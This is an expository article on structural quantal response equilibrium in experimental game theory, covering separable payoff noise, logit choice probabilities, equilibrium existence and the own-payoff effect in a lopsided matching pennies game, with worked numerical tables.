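# Structural quantal response equilibrium and its separable noise assumption in laboratory game data

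## Games, Nash equilibrium and the scatter in laboratory play

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's earnings also depend on what other people do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). Players in the model tend to choose actions that pay better, but they sometimes make mistakes and expect others to do the same. In the original, "structural" version, mistakes happen because random noise shifts the payoff of each action and the player takes the action with the highest total. Economists call this noise separable because it attaches to a player's own action and does not depend on what anyone else does.

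Structural quantal response equilibrium has become a standard tool for analysing experiments in which people play games for money. Economists have argued over its separable noise, some holding that it lets the model fit anything and others that it stops the model from fitting data it should fit. Economists added the noise so that they could compare an exact theory with untidy data, and both complaints stem from the difficulty of that comparison.

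### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

A game in *normal form* specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Everyone chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. In matching pennies, for example, two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin showing heads or tails. Row wins a dollar from Column if the coins match and loses a dollar to Column if they differ. In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

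| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player may choose one action with certainty or randomise. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and the probabilities sum to one. An action's *expected payoff* is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities with which the other players choose their actions. If Column shows heads with probability q, then Row wins a dollar from heads with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, so the expected payoff of heads is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The expected payoff of tails is 1 − 2q. With more than two players, each combination of the others' actions is weighted by the product of their separate probabilities, because they choose independently.

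An action is a *best response* if no other action has a higher expected payoff. Row's best response is heads when q is above one half and tails when q is below one half. At exactly one half, heads, tails and any mixture of the two give Row the same expected payoff. Column wants the coins to differ, so Column's best response is whichever side Row is less likely to play, and Column is indifferent when Row is equally likely to play either.

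A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players show heads half the time. If Column favoured heads even slightly, Row would do best by always showing heads, but then Column would do best by always showing tails. The same reasoning rules out every other lopsided strategy for either player.

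In a Nash equilibrium, a player can put positive probability only on actions with the highest expected payoff, so an action whose expected payoff is even slightly lower is never played.

### What an experimenter sees

Experimenters set the cash payoffs in advance, so nobody has to infer the payoff table from behaviour. The cash amounts may not fully reflect what subjects value, since some may dislike risk or care about what the other player earns. *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1991) describes a fairly typical procedure. The experimenters recruited Caltech undergraduates in groups of 12 or 16 and seated them at computer terminals separated by partitions. Each subject drew an envelope that assigned them the role of "red" or "blue" player for the whole session. The experimenters read the instructions aloud, quizzed everyone on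 the rules, and paid each subject in private at the end. No subject faced the same opponent twice.

The change of opponents matters because Nash's definition, applied to a payoff table, concerns a game that people play once. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, recount the early history of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by "defecting" whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither defected. In 1950, two researchers at the RAND Corporation had partners play the game with each other more than a hundred times. Nash later pointed out that the theory for a single play might not apply when players can punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds. Later experimenters therefore draw new pairs at random each round, or follow a schedule in which each red player meets each blue player once, so that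 subjects gain experience of the game without building up a history with one another.

The data are mostly counts: how many times the players in a given position chose each action. Dividing by the total gives choice frequencies, which researchers compare with the theory's predicted probabilities. Pooling the counts can hide differences between subjects. A frequency of 70 percent heads could come from subjects who all randomise at 70 percent, or from a population in which seven in ten always show heads. Researchers also choose which rounds to pool. El-Gamal and colleagues note that economists commonly throw away the first few "noisy" rounds; they kept these rounds because they wanted to study learning.

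### Impossible data and equal mistakes

Suppose a game's Nash equilibrium puts probability 1 on action A, and 99 of 100 subjects choose A while one chooses B. The usual statistical measure of a theory's fit is its *likelihood*, the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data. Here the likelihood is 1^99 × 0 = 0. It would also be 0 if all 100 subjects had chosen B, so it can't distinguish a small deviation from a complete failure of the theory. A rival theory that puts probability 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B gives the original choices a likelihood of about 0.004, which is small but which researchers can compare with the likelihoods of other theories.

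Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood:

log L = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times player i chose action j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of that choice under the theory. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, use the same sum with frequencies in place of counts, and the convention that 0 log 0 equals 0. An action that nobody chose therefore drops out of the sum. But if anyone chose an action to which the theory gives probability zero, the whole sum is minus infinity, however well the theory fits the other choices.

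El-Gamal and colleagues named this the *zero likelihood problem*. They thought researchers could avoid it either by discarding the observations that have probability zero under the theory, as some had done, or by using a model that gives every possible outcome positive probability. They chose the second option because they considered discarding data ad hoc.

Stray choices are common, which makes the problem more serious. According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), there is overwhelming laboratory evidence that subjects do not play Nash equilibrium, and their choices are often far from it. Matching pennies avoids zero probabilities because both actions have probability one half in equilibrium. Even there, the theory allows only for sampling error around one half, so a steady 60 percent of heads over thousands of choices would count heavily against it.

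The other difficulty is that Nash equilibrium ignores the size of mistakes. Suppose that, given what the others do, three actions have expected payoffs of $10.00, $9.99 and $0. Nash equilibrium puts probability zero on both the second and the third, although choosing the second forgoes one cent and choosing the third forgoes ten dollars. If the second payoff rises by two cents, the predicted probability of that action jumps from zero to one. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the choice of one strategy over another as "independent of the magnitude of the payoff difference".

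Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 primer that subjects' behaviour typically varies systematically with payoff incentives, even where the average choice is far from the equilibrium. A usable theory therefore has to make mistakes that lose little payoff more likely than mistakes that lose a lot, as well as giving small probabilities to the actions that the equilibrium neglects.

### Earlier models of error

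Psychologists had found the same pattern long before, in experiments without games. L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s and R. Duncan Luce in the 1950s studied how people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder. Subjects seldom err when the difference is large, but as it shrinks, the share of correct answers falls towards one half, the rate expected from guessing. One way to describe this is to suppose that subjects perceive each signal with a random error and report whichever seems stronger. Luce also proposed a ratio rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities of all the options.

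Luce's rule becomes a theory of economic choice if expected payoffs replace brightness. Two actions worth 1 and 3 dollars would have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. If the player receives ten dollars extra whatever happens, the payoffs become 11 and 13 and the probabilities become 11/24 and 13/24. Game theory treats such a constant as irrelevant because adding it to all of a player's payoffs leaves every best response unchanged. The rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative, as half of those in matching pennies are.

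In the *random utility models* that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, a person picks the option with the highest utility, which includes a random element whose distribution the researcher specifies. McFadden applied these models to how commuters choose a route. The random element can represent things the person knows but the researcher cannot see, such as a dislike of buses. Signorino (2003) notes in *Structure and Uncertainty* that researchers also attribute it to bounded rationality, meaning that the person misperceives the options or makes mistakes in carrying out the choice. McFadden's best-known version, the *logit* model, applies an exponential function to each payoff and then takes Luce's ratio. Actions worth 1 and 3 dollars then have probabilities of about 12 and 88 percent, and these stay the same when both payoffs rise by ten dollars, because only the difference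 between the payoffs matters.

Game theorists, meanwhile, were using errors to choose among Nash equilibria, since many games have several and some are implausible. Reinhard Selten in 1975 and Roger Myerson in 1978 kept only the equilibria that survive when opponents might occasionally "tremble" and play the wrong action. John Harsanyi in 1973 added random disturbances to the payoffs themselves. In all of this work the errors shrink to zero in the limit, so they cannot explain why a tenth of the subjects in an experiment did something odd.

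*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) introduced lasting trembles into the analysis of laboratory games. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a pile of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which makes the pile grow and gives the other player the next choice. In the three-move version that El-Gamal and colleagues used, the first player can take $4 and leave $1. If the first player passes, the second can take $8 and leave $2. If the second also passes, the first can take $16 and leave $4. If the first player passes again, the second gets $32 and the first gets $8.

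A selfish player should take at the last move, because taking pays $16 and passing pays $8. The opponent, foreseeing this, should take one move earlier, and the same reasoning runs back to the start, so the first player should take at once. Few subjects do this. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players suspect some opponents of being altruists who always pass, which can make passing early profitable even for a selfish player. They also included a random error. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article for Caltech's alumni in *Engineering & Science*, describes this as the chance that a player "might hit the wrong key".

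El-Gamal and colleagues modeled a simple version of such an error. With some probability α, a player trembles and chooses a move by flipping a fair coin. Every move then has a probability of at least α/2, so every sequence of play is possible and the zero likelihood problem goes away. The players know α and allow for it, so the errors are part of the equilibrium. But the chance of an error doesn't depend on how much money it loses. If both players expect the next mover to take, passing costs $2 at the first move, $4 at the second and $8 at the third, yet the chance of passing by mistake is α/2 each time. With α at 10 percent, one selfish player in twenty would pass at the last move and lose $8, and the same share would pass if the loss were only eight cents.

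Altruism did no better at explaining why players passed. In a further experiment, McKelvey and Palfrey used a pile that did not grow, which gave generous players no reason to pass, yet over half of the games still went past the first move. By 1994 the Caltech magazine was reporting a new approach from the two of them and their student Mark Fey. It assumes that every player intends to take the money, that it is common knowledge that players sometimes make mistakes, and that players make a mistake less often the more money it loses them.

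Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, required that the probability of an action in a game never fall as its expected payoff rises, and used a rule in which probabilities are linear in payoffs. With two actions, the gap between their probabilities is a constant t times the gap between their expected payoffs. If t is 0.2 per dollar, an action that pays $1 more than the other has a probability of 60 percent, and one that pays $3 more has 80 percent. At a gap of $5 or more, the better action has a probability of 100 percent, so the theory, like Nash equilibrium, rules out even a single choice of the worse one.

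The logit model has no such stopping point, but McFadden built it for one person choosing among options with fixed values. In a game, the value of each action depends on what the other players do. If Column shows heads 60 percent of the time, heads is worth 20 cents to Row on average and tails −20 cents. Row's noisy choices then lean towards heads, which changes the value of Column's actions and so how often Column shows heads. Nobody had yet supplied a general rule, for any number of players and actions, that makes errors less likely the more money they lose, rules no action out, and gives players correct expectations of one another's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey supplied one in 1995 by building statistical models of choice into the equilibrium.

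## How separable perturbations turn payoffs into choice probabilities

Fixed beliefs about the other players give each of a player's actions an expected payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey then model the player's choice much as McFadden modeled a commuter's choice of route. They add a random amount, called the *payoff perturbation* or noise, to each expected payoff, and the player takes the action with the highest total.

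In the earlier matching pennies example, Row expects 20 cents from heads and −20 cents from tails because Column shows heads 60 percent of the time. Separable noise adds a perturbation to each payoff, x_H for heads and x_T for tails, in dollars. Row shows heads if 0.20 + x_H is greater than −0.20 + x_T, which means x_T − x_H is less than 0.40. A researcher cannot see the perturbations but can assume a distribution for their difference. If every difference between −$1 and $1 is equally likely, Row shows heads 70 percent of the time, because 70 percent of that interval lies below 40 cents. If the interval runs from −$5 to $5 instead, the result is Rosenthal's linear rule with t at 0.2 per dollar. Under both, Row always chooses the better action when the payoff gap is more than $5, because no difference in the noise can outweigh a gap that large.

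Suppose a player has three actions with expected payoffs of $1, $2 and $3, and the perturbations come out at 1.5, −0.2 and −0.9. The totals are 2.5, 1.8 and 2.1, so the player takes the first action, although its expected payoff is the lowest. If the perturbations had been 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the totals would have been 1.3, 2.4 and 3.1, and the player would have taken the third. Each possible draw of the perturbations is a point in a space with one axis per action. The expected payoffs divide that space into regions, one for each action, in which that action has the highest total. The probability of an action is the probability that the draw falls in its region.

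In symbols, let U = (U₁, …, U_J) be the expected payoffs of a player's J actions, and let the noise vector x = (x₁, …, x_J) have joint density f. The region for action j is

Rⱼ(U) = {x : Uⱼ + xⱼ ≥ Uₖ + xₖ for every action k}

and the probability of action j is the integral of the density over that region:

Pⱼ(U) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x in Rⱼ(U).

The rule that turns the vector U into the probabilities P₁, …, P_J is the player's *structural quantal response function*. "Quantal" is a statistical term for a choice among separate options, and "structural" means that the rule comes from assumed perturbations. Velez and Brown (2019) point out in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that this function depends on the noise distribution and not on the payoff table. The table affects the probabilities only through the expected payoffs.

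The noise needs a density so that exact ties have probability zero. If each perturbation were instead $1 or −$1, decided by its own coin flip, actions worth $1 and $3 would tie at $2 a quarter of the time, and nothing in the model would break the tie. According to *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025), many formulations of the model assume a density without stating it. Most also let the noise take any value, however large, so every action has some chance of being chosen and the zero likelihood problem disappears. Velez and Brown don't require this unlimited range, so their version also covers noise confined to an interval, like the noise that produces Rosenthal's rule.

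### Why only payoff differences matter

Action 1 beats action 2 when x₂ is less than U₁ − U₂ + x₁, and it beats action 3 when x₃ is less than U₁ − U₃ + x₁. Holding x₁ at some value t, adding up the density over all values of x₂ and x₃ below those limits, and then letting t run over all its values gives

P₁(U) = ∫ ∫ ∫ f(t, x₂, x₃) dx₃ dx₂ dt,

where x₃ runs from −∞ to U₁ − U₃ + t, x₂ runs from −∞ to U₁ − U₂ + t, and t runs from −∞ to ∞. The expected payoffs appear only in the upper limits, and only as differences, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing under any noise distribution, just as it changes nothing under McFadden's logit. Goeree and colleagues, in their 2005 paper, list this among several restrictions on behaviour that additive noise brings with it.

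Noise common to all actions also cancels out, so a mood that adds the same random amount to every action's payoff does not change the player's choice. The average of the noise matters only if it differs between actions, in which case it acts as extra payoff for the actions with the higher average. Most definitions rule this out by setting the average to zero for every action.

### Extreme-value noise and the logit formula

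For most distributions a computer has to approximate the integral, but the extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, gives a short exact formula. A draw from it falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Its density is bell-shaped with a long right tail, and its standard deviation is about 1.28. Its mean is about 0.58 rather than zero, but this doesn't affect the choice probabilities because the noise has the same mean for every action.

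Suppose the noise on each action is an independent draw from this distribution, divided by a positive number λ, the *precision*. A larger λ makes the noise smaller. Some researchers instead multiply the draws by the *error rate* μ = 1/λ. If xⱼ is the draw for action j before division, action j has the highest total when xₖ is less than xⱼ + λ(Uⱼ − Uₖ) for every other action k.

First hold xⱼ at the value t. The draws are independent, so the probability that all the others fall short is the product of their separate probabilities, which are exp(−e^(−t) · e^(λ(Uₖ − Uⱼ))) for each k. The density of xⱼ at t is e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). Multiplying all of these together adds up the exponents, and letting t run over all its values gives

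Pⱼ = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−S · e^(−t)) dt, where S = Σₖ e^(λ(Uₖ − Uⱼ)).

The sum S includes action j itself, whose term is 1 and comes from the density. Now replace e^(−t) by a new variable s, which runs from 0 to infinity. The integral becomes ∫ e^(−S·s) ds, which equals 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by e^(λUⱼ) gives the *logit quantal response function*:

Pⱼ = e^(λUⱼ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ)

This is McFadden's formula with expected payoffs in place of the fixed values of commuting routes. For actions with expected payoffs of $1, $2 and $3, it gives these probabilities:

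| Precision λ (per dollar) | $1 action | $2 action | $3 action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 5 | less than 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

At λ = 0, payoffs have no effect and the player chooses uniformly at random. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1, as in an exact best response. At λ = 1, the $3 action is about 2.7 times as likely as the $2 action, which is about 2.7 times as likely as the $1 action. Under logit, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on λ and the difference between their payoffs.

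The value of λ has no meaning without a unit of money. A λ of 1 per dollar is the same as 0.01 per penny.

Normally distributed noise gives the *probit* model. With two actions, the difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the probability of the first action is Φ((U₁ − U₂)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the difference. With three or more actions there is no such simple formula. If the two kinds of noise have the same variance, logit and probit are hard to tell apart over the range where most choices fall. At λ = 1 per dollar, a payoff gap of $1 gives the better action a probability of 73 percent under logit and 71 percent under probit, and a gap of $3 gives 95 percent under both. Their error rates differ greatly at large gaps. A player would make an $8 mistake about once in 3,000 choices under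 logit and about once in 200,000 under probit.

### What "separable" means

In all of this, the other players have mattered only through the expected payoffs. That is a consequence of separability. Let *a* be a list of actions, one for each player, and let aᵢ be player i's own entry in the list. Velez and Brown write player i's utility as

uᵢ(a) + xᵢ(aᵢ).

The first term is the payoff in the experimenter's table, and it depends on what everybody does. The second term is the noise, and it depends on player i's own action alone. In matching pennies Row draws two numbers, one for heads and one for tails, and the number for heads applies whether Column shows heads or tails. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row's average utility from heads is

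q(1 + x_H) + (1 − q)(−1 + x_H) = (2q − 1) + x_H.

Averaging over Column's actions changes the payoff but not the noise x_H, so the total for H is the expected payoff plus the same x_H, whatever Row believes about Column.

The noise in Harsanyi's 1973 model has the form xᵢ(a), with a separate number for every combination of the players' actions. In matching pennies, Row would draw four numbers, one for each cell of the table. Harsanyi used this noise to explain mixed strategies. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, players are indifferent between the actions they use, so they have no reason to choose them with the probabilities that the equilibrium requires. In Harsanyi's model, each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly, and only that player sees the fluctuations. Each player nearly always has a strict favourite, but the favourite varies with the fluctuations, so the player's choices look random to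 anyone else. As the fluctuations shrink, the frequencies of the players' actions approach the mixed equilibrium probabilities.

Under Harsanyi's noise, the amount added to Row's expected payoff from heads is q times one number plus 1 − q times another, so it changes with Row's beliefs. Suppose that all four numbers are independent normal draws with a standard deviation of $1. If Row is sure what Column will do, the noise on each action is a single draw. If Row expects Column to flip a coin, the noise is the average of two draws, which partly offset each other, so its standard deviation drops to 71 cents. Suppose also that two games have the same expected payoffs, with one of Row's actions paying $1 more on average than the other. Row takes the better action about 76 percent of the time if Column's choice is certain, and about 84 percent of the time if Column flips a coin. No function of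 the expected payoffs alone can produce both probabilities, which is why, as Velez and Brown note, quantal response functions are not well-defined in Harsanyi's model.

Separable noise preserves that function, which is useful in practice. An experimenter who has observed how often the other players chose each action can calculate a player's expected payoffs directly, then analyse that player's choices with standard statistical methods for choices among fixed options.

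Separable noise cannot represent a taste or an error that varies with what the other players do. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe it as an approximation. A player's true payoff always equals the payoff in the researcher's table plus some correction, which in general depends on how the others play. Structural QRE replaces that correction with a random number that does not depend on their play. Haile and colleagues think this might be useful if the table is already close to the true payoffs.

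Theorists still use Harsanyi's more general noise for other purposes. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, study games with sequential moves and give each player an independent shock for every way the game can end. In the three-move centipede game, each player has four shocks. They use the shocks to decide which Nash equilibria are plausible, as Selten and Myerson did with trembles.

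### Mistakes or private tastes

Economists interpret the noise in the same two ways as the random element in McFadden's models. The first is that it represents mistakes, perhaps because working out what each action is worth takes effort. This interpretation is closest to the psychologists' experiments with lights and sounds, in which the same person may answer differently when they hear the same two sounds again.

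On the second reading, the perturbation is part of what the player wants. Goeree and colleagues mention differences between individuals in risk aversion, envy and altruism. Some of these could be included explicitly in the payoffs, but Goeree and colleagues expect that something will always be left over. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) treats each player as a population that shares one payoff function, with the perturbations representing individuals' idiosyncrasies towards each action. On this reading, players are ordinary maximisers with private information. Game theorists already knew how to analyse this as a Bayesian game, in which players know their own payoffs but have only probabilities for everyone else's. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) showed an equivalence between quantal response equilibrium and Bayesian games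 of this kind.

Haile and colleagues add that researchers need not take the perturbations literally and can treat them as a way to smooth best responses, so that a small change in payoffs produces a small change in behaviour.

Reading the noise as mistakes or as unmeasured tastes leads to the same formula, so pooled choice frequencies cannot distinguish the two. At λ = 1, a player facing payoffs of $1, $2 and $3 earns about $2.58 on average, 42 cents less than by always taking the best action. Advice would help the player if the loss comes from mistakes, but not if the player gave up the money for something the experimenter did not measure. Repeated choices by the same person may help distinguish the two readings, since a stable taste should make each person consistent from round to round, while fresh mistakes should make the same person's choices vary.

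Separability fits parts of both readings poorly. Separable noise can represent a taste for cooperating, because that taste attaches to the player's own action. But someone who hates being exploited in a prisoner's dilemma minds cooperating only when the other player defects, and envy and altruism also depend on what both players end up with. Harsanyi's noise suits these tastes about outcomes better. Miscalculation has a similar problem. A player who is sure of the opponent's action can read the payoffs from one column of the table, whereas a player who is unsure has to weigh several columns. Separable noise with a fixed distribution makes errors equally large in both cases, which would be odd.

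### Assumptions that usually come with separability

Separability restricts what the noise may depend on, but it does not determine whether the noise is similar across actions or stays the same across games. Researchers nearly always add assumptions about both, and the consequences of these assumptions are easy to confuse with those of separability.

The most common assumption about the perturbations is that they are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). Every action's perturbation comes from the same distribution, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Haile and colleagues wrote in 2007 that every application they knew of made this assumption, most of them with extreme-value noise. The logit derivation uses independence to multiply the separate probabilities together, and identical distribution to use the same distribution for each.

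Independent noise can be hard to believe when actions are similar. If subjects can set a price of $1.00, $1.01 or $5.00, one who overrates $1.00 probably overrates $1.01 as well. Models such as *nested logit* allow for this by grouping similar options and letting the noise within a group be correlated.

*Exchangeability* is a weaker requirement than i.i.d. noise. The joint density must stay the same under every reordering of the actions, so that, for example, f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₃, x₁, x₂). Correlated normal perturbations are exchangeable if they have equal means, equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. Nested logit noise is not exchangeable, because its joint density depends on which actions share a group.

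If the noise is exchangeable, choice probabilities depend on the actions' payoffs and not on their names. Goeree and colleagues give the example of payoffs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the payoffs become 2, 3 and 1, the probabilities must become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Two actions with equal payoffs therefore have equal probabilities. Raising the payoff of one makes it more likely and the other less likely, so players choose the action with the higher payoff more often. Economists call this *payoff monotonicity*.

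If separable noise is not exchangeable, players may choose a worse action more often than a better one. Goeree and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent normal noise, which has a variance of 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the other two. The second action almost always loses to the third because neither payoff moves much, while the first sometimes rises above both. Goeree and colleagues put the probabilities of the first and third actions at about one half each, but a variance of 10 gives roughly 26 and 74 percent. Either way, players almost never choose the second action, although it pays more than the first. This cannot happen with only two actions and independent normal noise, because the difference between the two draws is symmetric around zero even if their variances are unequal, so the better action always has a probability above one half.

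*Noise invariance* means that the noise has the same distribution for every payoff table. Neither invariance nor exchangeability implies the other. Noise that is always larger on the first action than on the others can be invariant, and exchangeable noise can grow with the stakes. Velez and Brown include invariance in their definition of the theory.

Under invariance, the noise stays the same when the payoffs double from $1, $2 and $3 to $2, $4 and $6. At λ = 1, the choice probabilities then move from 9, 24 and 67 percent to about 2, 12 and 87 percent, because the gaps between the payoffs have grown relative to the noise. If the noise also doubles, which is equivalent to halving λ, the probabilities return to 9, 24 and 67 percent.

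Goeree and colleagues doubt that noise stays the same when payoffs change greatly in scale, since a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. Haile and colleagues are less sure that noise should grow with the stakes. Part of the model's appeal is that it predicts people make costly mistakes less often than less costly ones, and noise that grew in proportion to the payoff differences could remove this pattern.

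## From noisy choices to an equilibrium

Row's quantal response function takes Column's behaviour as given, but Column is also responding to Row, with the same kind of noise, so a change in either player's choices leads the other to adjust. McKelvey and Palfrey defined an equilibrium as a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities are the noisy response to everyone else's, so no player adjusts further.

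Let σ be a list of mixed strategies, one for each player. The list determines the expected payoff of every action, U(σ), and the quantal response functions P turn those payoffs into a new list of mixed strategies. A *structural quantal response equilibrium* is a list σ* that comes back unchanged:

σ* = P(U(σ*)).

σ* is a *fixed point*. A Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, with best responses in place of quantal responses. Both assume that players know how often the others choose each action, and in a QRE those frequencies include the others' mistakes.

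The equilibrium assumption is easiest to defend when players have had time to learn. At a fixed point, the frequencies players observe match the ones they expect, so experience gives them no reason to change. People playing a game for the first time can only guess how others will play. Goeree and colleagues report that one experimentalist liked the quantal response part of the model but not the equilibrium part.

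### Why an equilibrium always exists

Suppose two players face the same choice between two actions, and each expects the other to take the first action with probability p. Each player's noisy response is the probability that they then take the first action themselves, and it changes smoothly as p runs from 0 to 1. On a graph of the response against p, the curve starts at or above the diagonal, where the response equals p, because no probability is below 0. It ends at or below the diagonal because no probability is above 1. The curve has no breaks, so it meets the diagonal somewhere, and that point is an equilibrium.

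Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to any number of players and actions. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible lists of mixed strategies form such a set. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, and the choice probabilities change continuously with the payoffs because the noise has a density. Best responses can jump, as Row's does in matching pennies when Column's probability of heads crosses one half, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply to them directly.

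The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that there is only one, and it gives no method for finding it.

### A lopsided game of matching pennies

In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues use a version of matching pennies in which one of Row's winning payoffs is X dollars:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | X, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

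Let p be the probability that Column plays Left and q the probability that Row plays Up. Row expects (X + 1)p − 1 from Up and 1 − 2p from Down. Column expects 1 − 2q from Left and 2q − 1 from Right. When X is 1, the game is ordinary matching pennies. When X is 9, Row's expected payoff is 12p − 2 higher from Up than from Down, and Column's is 2 − 4q higher from Left than from Right.

In the Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent between their two actions, so 12p = 2 and 4q = 2. Column therefore plays Left with probability p = 1/6, and Row plays Up with probability q = 1/2.

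Putting the two payoff gaps into the logit formula gives the conditions for a logit equilibrium:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(12p − 2)))

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2 − 4q))).

Each unknown appears in the other's equation. One way to solve them is to guess p, calculate Row's response q, and then calculate Column's response to that q. The guess is right if Column's response equals it. At λ = 1 per dollar, four guesses give:

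| Guess for p | Row's response q | Column's response to q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.599 | 0.403 |
| 0.250 | 0.731 | 0.284 |
| 0.262 | 0.758 | 0.262 |
| 0.300 | 0.832 | 0.210 |

In equilibrium Row therefore plays Up about 76 percent of the time and Column plays Left about 26 percent of the time.

Using each response as the next guess does not lead to an equilibrium here. If Column starts at 50 percent Left, Row responds with 98 percent Up, then Column with 13 percent Left, Row with 38 percent Up and Column with 61 percent Left, and the numbers keep swinging. Bland and Turocy note that repeated substitution works when λ is small enough but may fail for larger values.

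At λ = ln 3 (about 1.10), this game has an equilibrium in which Row plays Up with probability exactly 3/4 and Column plays Left with probability exactly 1/4. Each player's better action is then worth $1 more than the other, which at this λ makes it three times as likely to be played. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) shows how to find such equilibria by solving linear equations.

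### The same equilibrium without mistakes

If the perturbations are private tastes, the λ = 1 equilibrium describes two players who never make a mistake. When Column plays Left 26 percent of the time, Row should play Up unless the perturbation on Down exceeds the one on Up by more than about $1.15, which happens 24 percent of the time. When Row plays Up 76 percent of the time, Column should play Right unless the perturbation on Left exceeds the one on Right by more than about $1.03, which happens 26 percent of the time.

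Each player's rule is a best response to the other's, so the pair is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, as every structural QRE is on this reading. The equivalence requires each player's draws to be independent of the other players' draws. If they were correlated, Row's own draw would give Row information about Column's, and the payoff Row expects from Up would vary with Row's draw.

### The own-payoff effect

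In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability one half whatever Row's prize X is, because Row's mix of moves has to keep Column indifferent and X doesn't appear in Column's payoffs. Raising X changes only Column's behaviour. Column plays Left less often, which keeps Row indifferent between Up and Down.

In the logit equilibrium, Row plays Up more often as X rises:

| X | Nash: Up | Nash: Left | Logit, λ = 1: Up | Logit, λ = 1: Left |
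|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Economists call this the *own-payoff effect*, and it does not depend on the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues prove it from the property that an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises and less likely when the other action's payoff rises. All separable noise of unlimited range has this property. When X rises, Row must play Up more often. If Row did not, Column would have no reason to play Left less often. Up would then offer Row a larger prize with at least the same chance of winning it, so Row would play Up more often after all. Column responds to Row's change by playing Left less often.

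Row's extra play of Up can last because Column's response is imperfect. When Row plays Up 76 percent of the time, Right is worth about $1.03 more to Column than Left, so a Column who best-responded would never play Left. A noisy Column still plays Left a quarter of the time, which is often enough to make Up the better action for Row. Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 primer that subjects in laboratory games of this type choose the action with the large prize more than half the time.

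### From random play to Nash equilibrium

As λ rises from zero, the logit equilibrium of the game with X = 9 moves along a curve:

| λ (per dollar) | Row: Up | Column: Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.17 |

As precision grows, Column's probability of playing Left falls steadily towards the Nash value of 1/6, while Row's probability of playing Up climbs to about 78 percent and then returns to one half. At low precision Row already reacts to the $9 prize, because Up pays several dollars more than Down on average, while Column has less at stake and still plays almost at random. As precision grows further, Column shifts towards Right and the advantage of Up shrinks.

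The curve ends at the Nash equilibrium because the logit probability of a worse action falls to zero as precision goes to infinity. Suppose that, as λ grows, a sequence of logit equilibria converges to a limit in which one action is worth ten cents less than another. The ratio of the worse action's probability to the better one's is then about e^(−0.1λ), which is already below 1 in 20,000 when λ is 100. Only the best actions keep any probability in the limit, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

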